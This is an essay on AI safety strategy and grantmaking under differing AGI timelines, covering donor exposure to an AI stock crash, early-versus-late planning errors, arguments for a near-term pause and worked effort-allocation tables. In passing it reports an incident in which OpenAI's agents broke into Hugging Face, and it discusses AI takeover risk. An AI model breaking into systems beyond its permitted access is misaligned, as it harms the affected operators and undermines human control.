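Austin Chen wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) for an AI safety strategy summit in October and published it in November with comments from about five people. One of the questions was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low", cited Claude's estimate of 10%, and said their own would be higher if anything. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, had a lot of their wealth in AI.

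Prices can move quickly. AI and chip stocks fell sharply within a couple of weeks in July 2026, according to Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness*. The fall hurt Situational Awareness, the hedge fund of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which shares its name with his widely read essay forecasting early arrival. Four months later Anthropic made its record stock market debut, so donors can't infer much about 2030 from two weeks of falling prices.

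After an 80% fall in value, Anthropic's 5% and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would still be worth about $41 billion, roughly 75 times what all funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Most of that isn't meant for AI safety, though. Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company, and it has suggested dealing with AI's effects on jobs as one use for the new fund. Whether safety grants survived a crash would depend mostly on what donors cut first. Coefficient's grants would depend mainly on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna.

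One of Chen's commenters suggested that a collapse might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in that world. That could be true of emergency work, since AI would be less likely to start improving itself soon, but it is doubtful for the field as a whole. If returns are logarithmic, cutting the budget by 80% makes the next dollar five times as useful, so leverage would have to fall by more than a factor of five to offset the gain. Taylor and MacAskill's advice that funders aim closer to 2035 also counts against the suggestion.

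A crash could also happen without AI slowing down. Chen's example was a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Donors could then lose their money just before advanced AI arrived, when the field had the least time to find other funding.

Donors can reduce both dangers by selling some AI shares now. They will then have money when researchers can use it if AI arrives late and the shares crash, and any gains they miss if AI arrives early and the shares soar would have been hard to spend in time. A foundation that wants to keep influence over a company has less freedom to sell. Slow projects benefit most from selling shares now, because a five-year programme that starts in 2027 still needs its fourth year's money in 2030. A funder could pay for all five years in advance.

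### The two errors compared

Safety researchers can prepare for advanced AI to arrive in 2028 and find that it takes until 2040, or they can make the opposite mistake.

| Error | Loss | How far people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for early, AI came late | Outdated tests and contacts | Almost fully, by doing the work again |
| Planned for early, AI came late | Public trust | Partly, over several years |
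| Planned for early, AI came late | Funding, after a crash | Partly, if donors sold shares beforehand |
| Planned for early, AI came late | Years of recruitment | Partly, though experience takes time |
| Planned for early, AI came late | Time lost because AI sped up | Not at all |
| Planned for late, AI came early | Unfinished slow projects | Partly, if the results are still useful |
| Planned for late, AI came early | Safety measures missing on arrival | Not at all if AI takes over |

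A takeover in 2040 would be just as permanent as one in 2028, although the last row is the usual reason for leaning towards early arrival. The two cases differ in how much time people have left to change their plans, as Delaney argued. The field would have ten years to train people and start slow projects if it became clear in 2029 that AI was at least a decade away. If it instead became clear in early 2028 that AI research would be automated by December, experienced researchers could switch projects, but there would be no time to train new ones.

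Ten years is long enough to recover a lot, but a field that starts recruiting late will still be short of experienced people.

Preparing for early arrival is therefore the easier mistake to correct, as long as the field keeps recruiting some people and doesn't make AI arrive sooner. The field can also avoid several of the other losses without taking anyone off urgent work. Forecasters can publish ranges instead of a single year, and donors can hold fewer AI shares.

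## The opposite complaint, that too few plans fit an arrival within two years

Nikola Jurkovic published *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* in November 2026, a week after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Jurkovic wrote that most nontechnical people in AI safety, such as those in policy and advocacy, were following plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. While Ord had worried that the community was betting too heavily on early arrival, Jurkovic thought that many of its members weren't preparing for it at all, whatever they said about when it would come.

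### Jurkovic's argument

His median forecast for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and he expects AI to greatly speed up AI research in 2027. The leading company may then fail to solve alignment during the takeoff. In a substantial share of the scenarios where it fails, he argues, people can avoid catastrophe only if developers pause or sharply slow their work within the next 6 to 12 months. A think tank that publishes its first useful report in 2029 would be too late to help in those scenarios.

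Jurkovic recommends that nontechnical people press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. He would have them turn to Congress and the White House only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wants outside technical researchers to investigate incidents for evidence of risk, and to measure AI progress and how companies use their computing power, which would make a pause easier to verify. He wants company staff to give those researchers access and time. He would still keep some people working on alignment and control in case superintelligence comes soon anyway.

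The forecast only partly supports this. Half of its probability falls after early 2028, and the argument applies only to worlds where alignment fails. The argument also shows that a pause would be valuable, but not that a few hundred more people could bring one about.

Jurkovic states his claim about nontechnical staff as an opinion, without a count. McAleese put that group at about 500 people in 2025, so "most" means more than 250. Many of them work at think tanks or for the European AI Office, which fits the claim. Herd and cousin_it, however, write in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that substantial money and effort already go to slowing AI.

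His own forecast has also moved a lot. In December 2024, his median for AGI was three years away. In February 2026, an update to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* moved it to the end of 2029, because progress had affected the world less than he expected. By 17 November it was back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. In nine months, the time he thought was left fell from almost four years to little more than one. A three-year project chosen in February because it fit his forecast would now finish after his median date.

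### Earlier versions of the complaint

Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had asked much the same question almost two years earlier. In January 2025, he wrote in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) that it was plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company with no loss of capability. He worried that so few detailed plans for this were public. He imagined a company that fully believed it would build AGI by 2027 and promised to carry out his plan, but would accept no more than a three-month delay. He made some suggestions but said they were nowhere near sufficient.

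The example of that imagined company leaves out governments. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* described Hobbhahn's proposals as a plan for when the main tools available are technical, and said that a plan built on government action would look very different. Under such a plan, the US government would oversee developers more closely, restrain the race between them and improve their security. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, part of a series on AI governance, made a related complaint about how policy work is divided. It called for more people to pursue change directly, through court cases, boycotts and corporate charters as well as legislation.

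Jurkovic's version is narrower than the other two, since he judges work by whether it can slow AI development within a year. Hobbhahn treated the company's schedule as nearly fixed and asked what could be done within it.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano made the most prominent case for slowing down at once. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but spoke as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published on 16 November, he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down.

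Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better. A company that discovers a serious danger in 2028 may want to stop, but stopping will not halt the race if China can steal its models or methods. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He expected repairs to take months, possibly 6 to 12.

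This is a stronger reason for haste than the takeover estimate alone. Security work that takes a year and must be finished before a safe slowdown has to start before the danger is obvious. This is true even if superintelligence will probably take longer than a year, which has a two in three chance by Christiano's figures.

He admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but didn't say what anyone there thought of the idea.

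### What could change within a year

A decision by two or three companies is at least quick. Legislation is slower, and the campaigns for it have very demanding schedules. On 18 November, California's governor received recommendations to limit how far AI systems may improve themselves and to place auditors inside companies. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (2026), a post by the activist Ben AI Safety, estimates that this many calls to state legislators would probably turn the recommendations into law. The number comes from an online model. The plan is to go from 50 calls by 1 December to the full total by 1 May 2027, which means more than tripling the total every month. If it only doubled each month, it would reach 1,600 by that date.

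Even after passing, most California laws don't take effect until 1 January of the following year, so a bill passed in summer 2027 would usually not take effect until 2028. An executive order would be faster. An urgency bill would be too, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Congress looks slower still. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and says the number has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, half of Congress would have discussed it in about 15 months, which is outside Jurkovic's window. The rate may be too high. The post says there were "a handful" in early 2023, and growth from about five to 40 in roughly three years is three doublings, or one a year. At that pace, reaching half of Congress would take almost three years. Talking about AGI is also a much smaller step than voting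 for a pause, and the post counts only about three members at a much more advanced stage of readiness.

A disaster could speed this up, which is why Jurkovic makes federal lobbying depend on one. But Patel's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), an interview with one of the Hugging Face investigators, is headed by the claim that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". If so, people who wait for an incident ten times as severe may wait too long.

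Public opinion offers some help, since large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, as Wiblin (2026) reports in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. But the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, and it is the job of grassroots groups to change that. Vael Gates, who used to run such a group, says in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that these groups have been very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, and wants money to reach them within weeks. Gates also says that grassroots work takes time, as does turning money into results, so some of the work will probably come too late for the short timeline that makes it urgent.

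Pressure on the companies is therefore the only one of Jurkovic's three routes that fits his deadline comfortably, and it depends on a few people whose views outsiders mostly don't know. The other two could still be worth pursuing, because they may succeed in 2029 even if they miss 2027.

### The three-date example with a higher chance of early arrival

Suppose "early" in the earlier example means by the end of 2028, and the chances of early, middle and late arrival are 60%, 25% and 15% instead of 30%, 40% and 30%. Leverage is still 3:2:1 and returns are logarithmic. Multiplying each chance by its leverage gives weights of 180, 50 and 15.

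| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Best share of effort at leverage of 3:2:1 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Supposed actual share | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Leverage that would justify the actual share | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Good done by the next unit at 3:2:1 (early = 1) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

With the new chances, the 70/20/10 split that looked excessive is almost exactly right. It does as much good as the best split would with a budget 1% smaller, compared with 13% smaller under the old chances. Its defenders now need to believe only that effort does 1.75 times as much good under early arrival as under late arrival, instead of seven times.

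People who call the split lopsided and those who call it sensible may therefore disagree only about dates. If the remaining probability always divides between middle and late arrival in the same proportion, a 70% share for early arrival is exactly right when the chance of early arrival is about 56%. AI Futures Project's November forecasts are probably above that figure, and Erdil's is far below it. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

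The two agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, and that the world needs a sensible plan in either case. But the difference is large when deciding how to divide effort. In the example, the best share of effort for the early scenario is about 32% if early arrival has a 20% chance, less than half the best share at a 60% chance.

The dispute is about leverage as well as forecasts. With the chances fixed at 60/25/15, the best early share is 60% if leverage is equal and 89% if it is 7:1.5:1. Disagreement about leverage can therefore move the answer about as far as the change of forecast did, which was from 45% to 73%. But most of the recent shift in the argument comes from the forecasts, which have changed a great deal since the spring, while leverage estimates have hardly changed.

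### Work that comes too late for one world and too soon for another

The example assumes that work meant for early arrival will be finished in time, which Jurkovic denies. Someone can expect automated AI research in 2028 and still spend 2027 founding an institute that won't have any influence until 2030.

Suppose only 30 of the 70 units meant for early arrival will produce results by the end of 2028, and the other 40 will take three to five years. The field's effort is then split 30/60/10 by when the results come, instead of 70/20/10.

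| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort by the date people plan for | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Effort by the date results arrive | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Good done by the next unit, chances of 30/40/30 (middle = 1) | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Good done by the next unit, chances of 60/25/15 (middle = 1) | 7.2 | 1 | 1.8 |

Both complaints are now true. Most of the work is on medium-length projects, so on either forecast, additional effort would do more good on very short or very long ones. Ord would notice that the field talks constantly about 2027 but has few people on ten-year projects, while Jurkovic would notice how little of its work will be done by next autumn.

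The shortage of work for early arrival is more certain than the shortage for late arrival. Work that takes until 2031 can't help if AI arrives in 2028, but it may well be useful if AI arrives in 2040. If it keeps half its value when AI arrives late, the late scenario has the equivalent of 40 units and is no longer short on either forecast, while the early scenario still is. The late scenario could still lack work that medium-length projects can't replace, however many there are, such as a theory that needs eight steps in sequence.

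The figure of 30 units is invented, and nobody has measured the true one. The eight grants and programmes discussed earlier are some evidence against Jurkovic's view, since all of them could produce something by 2028, while Coefficient's shift towards founding new organisations supports it. Funders could easily find out the true figure by asking every current grantee what it expects to have finished by November 2027.

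### Mowshowitz's two tests

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will be decided in 2027 and has no fallback. He wants a fallback because, when growth feeds on itself, a small error in the rate at which it speeds up can move the date by a lot. He has also seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, so he concludes that people need more time.

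Few projects pass both tests on their own. A campaign for a California law by May may have no follow-up if AI arrives later, and a doctorate won't be finished if it arrives within two years. Ord's career advice suggests a more lenient reading, in which only the field as a whole has to pass. This is harder to apply to an organisation, because one that spends its whole budget by next summer won't be around to help in 2029. It should at least know what its staff would do if advanced AI hadn't arrived by the expected date.

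Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, worries about a different missing fallback. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a Plan A, in which the world agrees to a pause, and a Plan C for when it doesn't. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the rest, then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead, perhaps two to six months, for alignment research. Before about 2023, most of the field thought a global pause very unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. Alexander thinks the field has since moved too far towards telling careful companies to stop alone and their employees to quit, which would ruin Plan C for little or no gain. His complaint doesn't apply to everyone who wants a pause. Jurkovic, for instance, wants company staff to help outside assessors, which they can only do by staying.

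In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She also argues that if people did stop, they would be unlikely to forget about AI for an extremely long time. If she is right about the second point, a pause would only delay the hard problem.

### If the urgent work succeeds

People work on a pause because advanced AI may arrive early, but a pause would itself make early arrival less likely. The size of that effect depends on how long the pause lasts. Christiano's could end once companies had fixed their security, which might move superintelligence from 2028 to 2029 and leave the field with the same urgent problems. The mutual pause in Plan C would last only as long as the companies' lead. But Alexander hopes that a global pause would last decades, and Lifland and colleagues want an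 industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and point to the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*. A pause of a decade or more would mean that advanced AI arrives late.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a pause long enough to turn any early arrival into a late one. The chances of early, middle and late arrival then go from 60/25/15 to 48/25/27, and the best split of work at leverage of 3:2:1 becomes about 65/23/12. Even a fairly unlikely pause therefore doubles the share of work that should go to late arrival. If the pause happens, the chances become 0/25/75 and the best split is 0/40/60. If everyone in the field had been campaigning for the pause, the field would be badly placed to use the time it gained.

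Alexander's list of work to do during the pause includes alignment research and raising human intelligence, which Benson-Tilsen also wants to work on for decades. The list also includes measures to "fortify" the pause so that it can last. Governments would need ways to check for cheating. If engineers started developing these only after a treaty was signed, governments would have to rely mostly on trust for the first years of the pause, and one that suspected a rival of cheating might restart its own programme.

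So the campaign and the slow work depend on each other more than their supporters tend to say. They also compete for people less than it seems, since most engineers and theorists wouldn't be much help lobbying in Sacramento by May.
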